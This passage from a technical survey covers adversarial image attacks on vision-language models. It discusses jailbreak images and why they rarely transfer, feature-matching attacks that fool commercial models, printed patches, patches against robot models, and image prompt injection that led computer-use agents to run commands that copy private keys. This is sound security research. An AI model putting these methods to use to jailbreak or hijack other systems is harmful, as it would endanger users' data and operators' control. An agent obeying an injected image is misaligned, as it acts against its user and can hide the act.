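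The Jacobian helps to explain both findings. Salman and colleagues' Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 149,504 independent pixel directions leave the embedding unchanged, to a first approximation. An image can change a great deal along these directions without noticeably changing the embedding. A few other directions have very large effects. The directions their search found moved the embedding about 100 times as fast as random ones and about 10,000 times as fast as those the Jacobian predicts should have no effect.

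R(x) is therefore extremely elongated. Adding random noise to an image and recording how far its tokens move would greatly underestimate how far an attacker can move them. A ball large enough to cover R(x) along its few sensitive directions will lie mostly outside R(x).

These results don't show that every possible V has an image that produces it. The summary embedding has far fewer numbers than the image, while LLaVA's V has seven times as many as the image. Every target was the embedding of a real photograph, so some image was already known to produce it. Matching a whole sequence of patch tokens seems harder. Zini and colleagues tried this with targeted attacks, which succeeded less than half the time even on the most vulnerable model.

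### Turning a change in features back into an image

An attacker can also start with the internal change and look for an image that produces it. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) did this with image classifiers. It used the early layers of a standard network as the encoder and trained a decoder to turn their features back into pictures. The attack scales the mean and spread of each feature channel, which mostly control style, such as colour and sharpness. For untargeted attacks, the scaling factor was at most 1.5.

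A decoder will produce some picture from almost any features, including features that no picture has. Xu and colleagues therefore require the picture to survive a round trip:

‖f(f⁻¹(B)) − B‖₂ ≤ a small constant

where B is the altered set of features. They penalise this gap during the attack as well, because an extreme change in style may not decode faithfully. The condition is a practical test of reachability, and it's close to Tyukin and colleagues' definition. A small gap proves that B is nearly reachable. A large one may only mean that the decoder is poor.

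The pictures differed from the originals by far more than an ordinary pixel budget allows, but they looked natural. When people were asked to choose the more realistic image of a pair, they chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, compared with 50% if they couldn't tell the difference. One classifier trained to resist pixel attacks was 77.8% accurate on ordinary images, 41.4% under PGD and 7.1% under the feature attack. Decoding the features without changing them left accuracy at 77.4%, so the decoder caused little of the drop.

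R(x) thus depends heavily on which images are permitted. A guarantee for pixel changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover a picture with slightly warmer colours. But in feature space, Xu and colleagues' images were about as far from the originals as PGD's were, so a limit on tokens may cover some natural-looking changes that a pixel limit excludes. This is a reason to study balls around V, even though they contain many points that no image can produce.

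### Comparing the two attacks fairly

Comparing an attack limited to "8/255 on pixels" with one limited to "10% on tokens" is not very informative, because the two budgets may allow very different shifts in V. Pan and colleagues' comparison on diffusion models has this weakness. A fairer method is to run the pixel attack first, measure the shift it causes in V, and limit the hidden-token attack to a shift of the same size.

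For each image, the experimenter saves the attacked picture as an ordinary file, loads it again and computes

Δ_pixel = P(E(x + δ)) − P(E(x))

The hidden-token attack is then allowed to change the tokens by no more in total than the pixel attack did (‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ_pixel‖₂), with the same question, target text and success criterion. Since a total limit lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few tokens, a second run should limit each token to the distance the pixel attack moved it.

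| Change to V | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The pixel attack's own shift | How much damage a reachable shift does |
| A random shift of the same length | How much damage comes from size alone |
| An optimised shift of the form Jδ, at the same length | The best that locally reachable directions allow |
| An optimised shift in any direction, at the same length | What the attacker gains from unreachable directions |

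For the third condition, standard software can compute Jδ for a given δ without storing LLaVA's Jacobian J, which has about 800 billion entries and would take up 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The result is only an approximation for larger changes, where the reachable set curves away from these directions.

One of the hidden-token searches should start from Δ_pixel. That shift is within the budget by construction, so the hidden-token attack can't do worse than the pixel attack if the experimenter keeps the best result found during the search. If a search that starts from zero does worse, it has missed a better solution within the budget.

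The direction of a shift can matter as much as its size, even among pixel attacks. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four systems that plan a car's path from camera images. With the same budget of 8/255, an attack aimed at unsafe driving consistently beat one that pushed the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values. Matching the length of the shift therefore makes a comparison between pixel and hidden-token attacks fairer, but the two attacks should also have the same objective. A pixel attack that targets the encoder's features is a poor substitute for one with that objective.

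A matched budget also doesn't meet the condition for the containment proof. The ball with radius ‖Δ_pixel‖₂ is guaranteed to contain only the shift that this one attack found, and another permitted image may move the tokens further. To estimate the radius needed to contain R(x), the experimenter can search for the pixel change that moves V the most. This search gives a lower limit on the radius and the Lipschitz bound gives an upper limit, but the two may differ by many orders of magnitude for a model of LLaVA's size.

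## Whether an attack carries over to another model

Most of the attacks above need the weights of the target model, or at least of its vision encoder. Companies keep the weights of their strongest VLMs private, so an attack on one of these models usually has to be developed on an open model and then transfer. In 2024, jailbreak images almost never transferred. By 2026, several teams had used open encoders to build images that often made commercial models describe the wrong scene. Both results seem sound, so any explanation has to account for both.

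### Jailbreak images that work on only one model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from the Prismatic suite, whose models combine different vision encoders and language models, so the team could vary one part at a time. They trained universal jailbreak images and used Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, to score how harmful and how useful the replies were.

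They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized against in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. No image worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

Attackers often improve transfer between image classifiers by optimizing one perturbation against several models at once. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, even on requests it was not trained on, but failed on every model outside that ensemble. Optimizing an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing it against one and reached the same loss. A plausible explanation is that an image has enough adjustable pixels to hold eight separate attacks, so optimization doesn't have to find a weakness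 that the models share.

Attacks transferred partially when the models were nearly identical. Four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights, but three trained on additional data. An image built on the first model raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. These percentages are the judge's scores, not shares of successful attacks. Further training also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, where the score without an attack was about 30%.

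One small difference in training blocked transfer. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model (two stages), while others train both together from the start (one stage). An attack image built on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model that had started from the same weights.

The team then took nine of these closely related models, held one out as the target and attacked the other eight. The images reached nearly the maximum score on every target except the two-stage model. Attacking an ensemble can therefore produce images that transfer, but in these experiments it did so only when the attacker already had models closely related to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues say that other transferable attacks may exist, but that they failed to find them despite serious effort.

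Rando and colleagues independently found poor transfer for jailbreak images built on Chameleon, the model with a codebook. That result is harder to interpret because some of their images failed even on the original model once it used its real tokeniser, so the failure of those images on a second model is little evidence about transfer.

### What happens when two models arrange their vectors differently

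In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues proposed an explanation based on where the attacker adds the perturbation. Their argument starts with a simplified network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries and reads a single score from it:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Now build a second network that uses the same vectors after an invertible linear transformation Q, such as a rotation, and adjust its readout to match:

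φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks compute the same function, so any change δ to the input x that fools one also fools the other.

A change to the vector is different. Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation d that shifts the first network's score by w · d, and adds the same d to the second network's vector. The second score shifts by

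w̃ · d = w · (Qd)

In two dimensions, let w be (1, 0) and let Q be a quarter turn. The attack d = (1, 0) changes the first network's score by 1. The second network's score depends only on the other axis, so the same d does not change it.

The shifts are equal when w · (Qd) = w · d. Gupta and colleagues write the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is stricter than necessary for a single attack because it guarantees that every d transfers.

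To see how likely transfer is, they let Q be a random rotation or reflection. With a limit on its Euclidean length, the best attack on the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular:

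average of |R| ≈ √(2 / πH)

For H = 4,096, the width of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens, this is about 0.012. An attack that moves the first network's score by 10 typically moves the second's by about 0.12, with the helpful and harmful directions equally likely.

Substantial transfer is extremely unlikely under this model:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the bound puts the chance that the second network shows even a tenth of the effect at no more than 2.6 in a billion. As H grows, the probability of exceeding a fixed level such as 0.1 falls exponentially, but the typical effect falls only as 1/√H. Going from 1,024 entries to 4,096 therefore halves the typical effect, from about 0.025 to 0.012. Gupta and colleagues say that the size of the harm falls exponentially, but their own formula gives this slower decline.

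The calculation describes networks that differ only by a random rotation. Real networks also compute different functions, and related ones may hardly be rotated relative to each other, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation is still useful because it shows that two models can give the same output for every input and yet respond quite differently to the same internal change.

### Experiments with classifiers and language models

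Gupta and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trained networks. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from different random starting weights. Each attack was a single perturbation meant to push 20 images from one class into another. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies that weren't used to build them. Perturbations added to hidden layers mostly failed on those copies, though they occasionally worked at the first layer, where the copies may not yet have diverged much. Neither building the attack on up to seven copies nor using a larger budget improved transfer.

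Transfer may have been easy for the pixel attacks in this comparison because their perturbations were allowed to be large. The smallest budget was 0.25, which is about 64/255 if pixel values range from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large can contain visible features of the target class, which any good classifier would respond to.

The language-model experiment used soft prompts, the optimised input vectors that Schwinn and colleagues also used for jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues placed 80 of these vectors before harmful requests and tested them on eight models, in three groups. Models in the same group used vectors of the same length. The prompts varied a lot in strength between random seeds, but even the strong ones almost never worked on another model in the group.

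The same kind of attack often transferred at full strength between 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which the team had fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps. When two of these versions processed the same text, the cosine similarity between their hidden vectors was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), supports the idea of a rotation more directly. It compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs, and rotating all of one model's vectors leaves it unchanged. Some pairs of independent models had a CKA of 0.99 despite a cosine similarity close to zero, as two rotated copies of the same representation would. However, the paper's formula omits the centring step, so a large component common to all inputs could also produce a high value.

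Text jailbreaks can transfer between VLMs in the Prismatic suite, where image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimised a string of text on pairs of Prismatic models, then appended it to harmful requests on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as those in the original pair. The choice of vision encoder made little difference, which is unsurprising because the team supplied no image.

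### A tension in the explanation

Gupta and colleagues' argument is weakest where they apply their theory to image jailbreaks. They treat the image as a perturbation of the language model's representations and compare it to a brain implant. In their derivation, the attacker adds the same vector d to both networks' representations. A pixel attacker instead adds the same δ to the image each model receives, and each model's encoder and projector turn it into a different shift in V. Under the derivation's definitions, this is a change to the input. If two VLMs computed the same function of images and text, a jailbreak image would therefore transfer perfectly between them, even if their internal representations differed.

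The failures must therefore come from differences in the functions the models compute. Two VLMs may agree on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an optimised image unlike anything in their training data. The rotation argument applies instead to hidden-token attacks, where someone copies an optimised η from one model to another.

Gupta and colleagues compared the visual tokens that different VLMs produced for 100 small photographs. No two models' tokens were similar after the projector, but VLMs built on the same language model had very similar vectors in its last layer. The team then optimised universal noise directly on the projector's output and found that it transferred to other VLMs. In their abstract, they attribute the transfer to models' representations aligning after the projector, although they had measured no alignment there.

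These findings are compatible if the similarity scores and the attack depend on different parts of the model. The scores compare two projectors' outputs for the same photograph. The added noise never passes through a projector, so its effect depends on how the language model responds to it. Two VLMs built on the same language model may respond to an added vector in much the same way even when their projectors produce different outputs for the same photograph. The fine-tuned Llama models are a close parallel.

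This reading predicts that noise on the tokens should transfer between VLMs with closely related language models but not between unrelated ones, as with the soft prompts. It also helps explain the two-stage result. If the twins' projectors ended up different, the same pixel change would shift V differently in each model. A good test would keep the language model fixed, train several projectors for it, and run both attacks on every pair.

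### Matching a target image across several encoders

Feature matching, which alters an image so that its encoder tokens move closer to those of a second image, transfers much better. To attack a commercial model, the attacker alters an image to match a target, such as a photograph of a kite, in several open encoders at once, then asks the commercial model to describe the result. If the attack works, the model describes a kite, although a person still sees the original scene.

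The best results so far come from IAU-FOA, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) present in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. In simplified form, it solves

minimise Σₘ ωₘ [ 1 − cos( zₘ(x + δ), zₘ(x_target) ) + λ · Mₘ ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

where zₘ is encoder m's summary of the whole image, Mₘ measures how badly the patches match, and the weights ωₘ change during the search. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders, the DINOv2 encoder and the small open VLM InternVL3-1B.

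A rotation can't defeat this objective in the way that it defeats a copied internal perturbation. The attack compares two images within the same encoder, and rotating both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged:

cos(Q⁻¹a, Q⁻¹b) = cos(a, b)

For the attack to carry over, the commercial model's encoder must therefore also place the altered image close to the target, but it may arrange its vectors in any orientation.

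To compute Mₘ, Jia and colleagues group each image's patch tokens into ten clusters and use optimal transport to find the closest overall match between the altered image's clusters and the target's. Clusters without a good counterpart have less influence. At every step, the attack also makes five copies of the altered image at different brightness levels, with random colour shifts, and averages their gradients. This discourages perturbations that work only with one rendering of the image.

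Both parts of the attack contribute a lot to its success. In a test with 100 image pairs on six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and 69.2% without patch matching.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five newer commercial models on 1,000 image pairs. The table also includes results for the two strongest earlier methods, run with the same surrogates and budget.

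| Target model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The figures for the five newer models are probably the most trustworthy in the paper, because Jia and colleagues did not use those models to choose their main settings. They chose the settings by measuring success on six older commercial models with 100 image pairs. On those six models, average success fell from 85.5% with the 100 pairs to 75.0% with all 1,000, so either the small set was easier or the settings suited it too well.

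The paper also has a theorem about transfer. It assumes, among other things, that matching the right clusters on the surrogate also pushes the target model in the right direction. Given that, the theorem shows that optimal transport does better than matching every cluster with every other. Because it assumes much of what an attacker would want to know, the theorem can't establish that the attack will transfer.

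### What makes feature matching transfer

Two other attacks from 2026 follow the same plan but compare features differently. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) developed FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It treats the sequence of patch tokens as a signal and matches its rapidly varying components, which carry the differences between patches. It also filters fine-grained patterns out of the pixel gradient, because these tend to be specific to the surrogate.

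The benefit of that filter depends on its strength. In a test on six models, average success was 62.8% without a filter and 69.0% with the chosen setting, but a weaker filter gave 60.5% and a much stronger one 53.5%.

PRAF-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also matches features from the encoders' middle layers. It selects layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the overall objective's gradient. It starts with a coarse version of the target image and adds detail in stages. Without the middle-layer features, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test with 100 pairs. The attack takes about 109 seconds per image, far less than the hours that Bailey and colleagues needed for a universal image.

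All three teams attacked GPT-5.4 with a budget of 16/255 and similar sets of 1,000 pairs. FRA-Attack succeeded 44.5% of the time, PRAF-Attack 60.8% and IAU-FOA 67.2%. The prompts and surrogates differed, but the comparison seems reasonable because the older methods scored about the same in each paper. M-Attack, for example, scored 23.4%, 23.0% and 21.9%.

Attacks transfer much better when they are built with more than one encoder. With three CLIP encoders, FRA-Attack succeeded on 76.8% of pairs against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With only one, the rates were 23% and 14%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell to 6%. Pulfer and colleagues similarly found that an attack on one public encoder usually fails after developers fully retrain that encoder. For the jailbreak images, however, even eight surrogates made no difference unless they were closely related to the target.

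Attack images can work on models that use a different kind of encoder from the one the images were built with. Yuan and colleagues built their attack images using only CLIP encoders and tested them on six open VLMs whose encoders came from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families. The success rate ranged from 28.0% on Gemma 3 to 87.1% on GLM-4.6V.

Attacks also transfer better with a larger pixel budget. Averaged over three commercial models, FRA-Attack succeeded on 4.0% of pairs at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. White-box attackers can often force a chosen sentence at 4/255 or less, while attackers who rely on transfer have to change the image more visibly and can control the description only approximately.

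Letting the commercial models reason before answering did little to protect them from FRA-Attack. With reasoning on, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. Yuan and colleagues infer that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image and that later reasoning can't recover the lost information.

Simple image processing weakened the attacks by different amounts. Averaged over six commercial models, JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. Slight Gaussian blurring weakened FRA-Attack much more, leaving success rates of 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4. An image built on one processing pipeline may therefore fail on another, even when the underlying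 models are similar.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) use a separate open VLM to decide where to change the image. They cover parts of the image, record how the model's answers change, and put more of the pixel budget into the parts that affect the answers most. They report success rates of up to 93% on commercial models without querying the target while building the image, and up to 97% when they can query it. These figures are best cases, so they aren't comparable with IAU-FOA's average.

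### How the success criterion changes the result

A success rate of 66.7% can include descriptions that match the target only loosely. The commercial model describes the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Yuan and colleagues and Wang, Ma and colleagues print scoring instructions for this kind of test, in which scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

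Results change a great deal with the threshold. The table shows FRA-Attack's success rates on three commercial models.

| Target model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

PRAF-Attack's success rate drops similarly on GPT-5.4, from 60.8% at a threshold of 0.5 to 31.8% at 0.7 and 17.7% at 0.8. Across all the commercial models in the two papers, about half to four fifths of the attacks that succeed at 0.5 also succeed at 0.7. If IAU-FOA's images followed the same pattern, its 66.7% success rate would fall to roughly 35% to 53% at 0.7. Its average similarity on the five newer models was 0.542, so many of its images probably scored close to the 0.5 threshold.

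A threshold of 0.5 is still a meaningful test. Four older attacks that hardly transfer all scored 0% on GPT-5.4, so two unrelated images rarely pass by chance. On Gemma 3, however, the same attacks scored between 9% and 16%, so some of FRA-Attack's 28.0% there may reflect vague descriptions or a lenient judge.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the attack without a similarity score, by extracting up to three main nouns from the target's description and looking for them in the description of the altered image. On GPT-5.4, 73% of descriptions contained at least one noun, 52% contained most of them and 20% contained all of them. The attacker can often change the apparent subject of the picture but has much less control over the details.

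### Changing a description and defeating a refusal

The two lines of research have different goals, which could explain why one kind of attack transfers and the other doesn't. VLMs learn to recognise many of the same objects, so if several encoders represent an image as a kite, there's a good chance another will too. A jailbreak image has no such shared concept to exploit, because no ordinary photograph makes safety-trained models comply with every harmful request. The search has to find some peculiarity in how one model responds to unusual visual tokens.

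A universal jailbreak is also harder to achieve than IAU-FOA's goal, because it has to work for many requests and overcome safety training, while IAU-FOA needs only a single description with roughly the right subject. Gupta and colleagues suggest three reasons why some earlier image attacks transferred: some made meaningful changes to the picture, some aimed for generally toxic text instead of compliance with each request, and some targeted a single case. They leave open which reason matters most.

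Other evidence suggests that an attack's goal doesn't fully explain whether it transfers. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues built images with goals other than jailbreaking on an ensemble of two VLMs, and these also failed to transfer. The attack's objective was computed on the model's text output. Removing the need to overcome a refusal therefore wasn't enough to make the images transfer, although an ensemble of two is a weak test.

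Gupta and colleagues list typographic jailbreaks, which write words into the picture, among the image attacks that transfer. These attacks aim to defeat refusals, but every model that can read text in images receives the same message. Because the changes are visible, these attacks don't show that a faint perturbation could also transfer, but they suggest that a jailbreak can carry over when it uses image content that many models interpret alike.

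Where the attacker measures the objective may therefore matter as much as the goal. An objective on the text output lets the search exploit any quirk of the surrogate's encoder, projector or language model. Feature matching moves the image's features towards those of a real photograph in several encoders at once, so the search has less room to exploit quirks that only one encoder has. Existing comparisons can't separate this effect from the effect of the goal, because the studies also differ in their surrogates, targets, budgets and success criteria.

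Success with feature matching on one task is also limited evidence that it will work on others. Yuan and colleagues tested only descriptions and left questions and longer conversations to future work. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found that a model forced to name the wrong object often contradicted itself when they asked further questions, even though they had full access to its weights. A commercial model that calls a dog a cat in its first description may also contradict itself when questioned further.

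A better experiment would vary the goal and the objective separately, with the same surrogates, budget and target models. One attack would optimize the text output of several VLMs toward a harmless description. Another would use feature matching, and the experimenter would count how often the target complies with requests it normally refuses. If the first attack failed to transfer, refusal could not be the main obstacle. If it transferred about as well as IAU-FOA does, the goal would explain most of the gap.

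## Attackers who can supply only an image

Most people who might attack a deployed vision-language model can only give it an image. Some upload it themselves. Others leave it where someone else's assistant or web agent will find it, or print it and place it in front of a camera.

| | User who uploads a file | Third party whose picture an assistant or agent reads | Person who places a pattern before a camera |
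|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usually a jailbreak | A false answer, or a harmful action by an agent | A wrong description, or a failed robot task |
| Knowledge | The exact question, and the weights if the model is open | Rarely the question, sometimes the model | Sometimes the encoder, rarely the exact scene |
| Permitted change | The whole image, without limit | One picture or one region of a page, usually faint | A small printed area |
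| Tries | Many, until the operator blocks the account | No feedback, but one post can reach many victims | Few designs, but every camera frame is another try |
| Who is harmed | People whom the output helps to hurt, and the operator | The user, and anyone whose data the agent can reach | The machine's owner and people nearby |

Published threat models often assume that an attacker who can supply only an image also knows things such an attacker normally wouldn't. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) alter an image so that the model treats the user's question as a different task. They build the image on public models by steering hidden states in the language model's middle layers, and report a 66% success rate on targets whose internals they didn't use. But their attacker knows the user's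 exact question in advance. Someone who posts an image on a web page normally doesn't, so they need one that works for many questions.

### When the change has to be invisible

Keeping the change to an image faint helps a user trying to jailbreak a chatbot only if a moderator reviews uploads or a filter checks for suspicious pictures, because the user has nobody else to deceive.

How well a third party has to hide an attack depends on the product. Someone who asks an assistant about a photograph has just seen it, while an agent that browses alone may be the only viewer until something goes wrong. People can see a printed patch, but they routinely ignore stickers and posters, so it only has to look ordinary.

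### From the file to the model

An image rarely reaches the encoder exactly as the attacker saved it. If an attacker raises one pixel value by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, software that halves the image by averaging neighbours removes the change completely. JPEG compression stores fine variations less precisely than broad ones, so it also erases part of the attacker's noise.

LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides an image into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. Cropping moves the picture relative to this grid, and a sideways shift of 7 pixels puts half of each square's perturbation in the next square. Many newer models cut large images into tiles and add a shrunken copy of the whole image, so the same perturbation has to work at two scales.

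Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, measured how much this processing weakens an attack. The target, LLaVA-NeXT-72B, had to pick the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and Zhu computed the noise on a related 7-billion-parameter model. With a noise budget of 32/255, the target chose a wrong breed for 46.2% of images when Zhu altered the pixels after preprocessing, and for 21.6% when Zhu altered them before it. Without an attack, it was wrong 9% of the time. Zhu had to rewrite the preprocessing code to compute gradients, and small differences from the original code may explain some of the attack's lower success rate.

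Copying the processing steps into the gradient calculation works only if the attacker knows them. If they vary or are unknown, the usual method is to optimise over random transformations:

maximise the average over T of log p(y | T(x + δ), q)

Here T is a random combination of transformations, such as a rotation, a change of size and a change of brightness. At each step the attacker draws a few such combinations and follows the average of their gradients, as IAU-FOA does with changes of brightness and colour. Averaging strengthens patterns that work under many conditions, while the gradients for a pattern that works only at one exact alignment point in different directions and mostly cancel. Each step takes more computation, and the result is only as general as the transformations used, so a patch trained for tilts of up to 30° may well fail at 60°.

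### A printed patch built from queries alone

Liu, Chen and Hu used this method in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (AAAI 2026) for an attacker who sees only the model's text replies and may send 10,000 queries. The patch starts as an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, and is usually 128 × 128 pixels. The attacker may change its pixel values by up to 16/255. This limits how much the picture changes, not how much the scene does, so a passer-by would still see a picture of a dog stuck to something.

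Without gradients, the search adds small random changes δₖ to the patch and asks the model about each version. It sets φₖ to +1 if the reply is similar enough to the target text and to −1 otherwise, then updates the perturbation Δ:

Δ ← Δ + Σ φₖδₖ / ‖Σ φₖδₖ‖

The rule thus adds helpful changes and subtracts unhelpful ones. But while every reply falls on the same side of the threshold, the sum is random noise and gives no direction, so the formula doesn't explain how a search starts from an ordinary description.

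During training, Liu, Chen and Hu varied the lighting, rotated the patch by up to 30°, changed its size by up to 15% and bent it slightly. They moved the background in similar ways to imitate a moving camera. Other terms in the objective keep the patch's texture close to its surroundings' texture. They then printed the patches and took 100 photographs. The table shows how often the reply matched the target text exactly.

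| Model | "I don't know", digital | "I don't know", printed | "I want to destroy the whole world together", digital | Same text, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 82.9% | 69.9% |
| Flamingo | 84.7% | 71.5% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 86.6% | 73.1% | 82.3% | 70.7% |

Printing lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points, although the digital tests used different scenes. Random transformations applied as a defence lowered the digital success rate on LLaVA only from 87.5% to 82.5%. The success rate of MF-Attack, an earlier attack without this training, fell from 56.7% to 34.3%.

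These numbers are high for an attacker with so little access, but there are reasons for caution. The query-only patch beat older attacks that used the model's gradients. An attacker with gradients could also run the query search, so those older attacks can't be the best that white-box access allows. All four models date from 2022 or 2023. A commercial operator could also notice an account that sends 10,000 nearly identical pictures.

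### Patches in front of a robot's camera

Vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attack these models with a patch that covers 5% of the image. The attacker needs access only to the encoders, and optimizes the patch to push the image's tokens away from their clean values and disturb their similarity to the words of the instruction, but not to make the robot perform a specific action.

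The table gives the share of tasks that failed, averaged over the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA with retrained encoder | 27% | 27% | 66% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (two cameras) | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π₀ (two cameras) | 15% | 19% | 46% |

OpenVLA failed every task, but a patch of random noise already did considerable harm. The second row shows the defence, which retrains the vision encoder and leaves the rest of the model alone. With E₀ for the original encoder, E for the new one and v ⊕ p for image v with patch p, it solves

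minimise ½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v ⊕ p) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term preserves the tokens of clean images, and the second pulls the tokens of patched images back to the same values. Xu, Koh and colleagues keep updating the patch during training and restart it from noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder trains on many patches. The defence removes almost all the harm from random patches. It is less effective against an older attack that uses the whole model's gradients and still makes 78% of tasks fail.

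Software pasted these patches into the simulated camera images, so they were never printed or subjected to changes in lighting and angle. The two-camera robots received a separate patch in each view, whereas a real sticker would appear in both views from different angles, and the wrist camera's view of it would change as the arm moved. The results are therefore better evidence of the encoders' sensitivity than of what a sticker on a workbench could do. Xu, Koh and colleagues noticed that the optimised patches look a little like robot arms. They suspect that the encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training picture.

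### Images aimed at computer-use agents

A computer-use agent works from screenshots, so any picture on the screen becomes part of its input. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked a Windows agent built on Llama 3.2 Vision. They hid a perturbation in a desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social media site, in a region covering about a seventh of the screen. For the attack to succeed, the agent had to output an exact program that would either exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website.

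Patches built for one request and one screen never worked on a different screen. Aichberger and colleagues then trained each patch on 12 requests and 12 screens, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. On new requests and new screens, these patches worked every time when the model always chose its most likely token, and 75–90% of the time with ordinary sampling. They often still worked after a change in the software that labels buttons and text for the agent.

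The attacks failed when the model changed. The team built one patch using three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked on those three but failed on a fourth. The tests also kept the patch in a fixed region with no icons over it and put the malicious post at the top of the feed.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced the attack to its effect on the computer. They placed a 700 × 500 pixel patch on web pages they controlled and limited pixel changes to about 32/255. The agent's real task was harmless, such as writing a short log, but the patch was meant to make it run a terminal command that would copy a private key, edit a settings file or stop a service. They tested each of five models on 120 cases, with a patch trained on that same model.

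| Model | Outputs the target command | Agent software accepts the action | Computer changes as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the command every time but never did any damage. A study that measured only the model's text would have ranked it the most vulnerable of the five. Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the first column as measured offline and the other two as measured online, so the drop from the first column to the second reflects both the agent software's rejections and the effects of page rendering, cropping and compression. In some successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then returned to the user's task, which would make the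 attack easy to miss.

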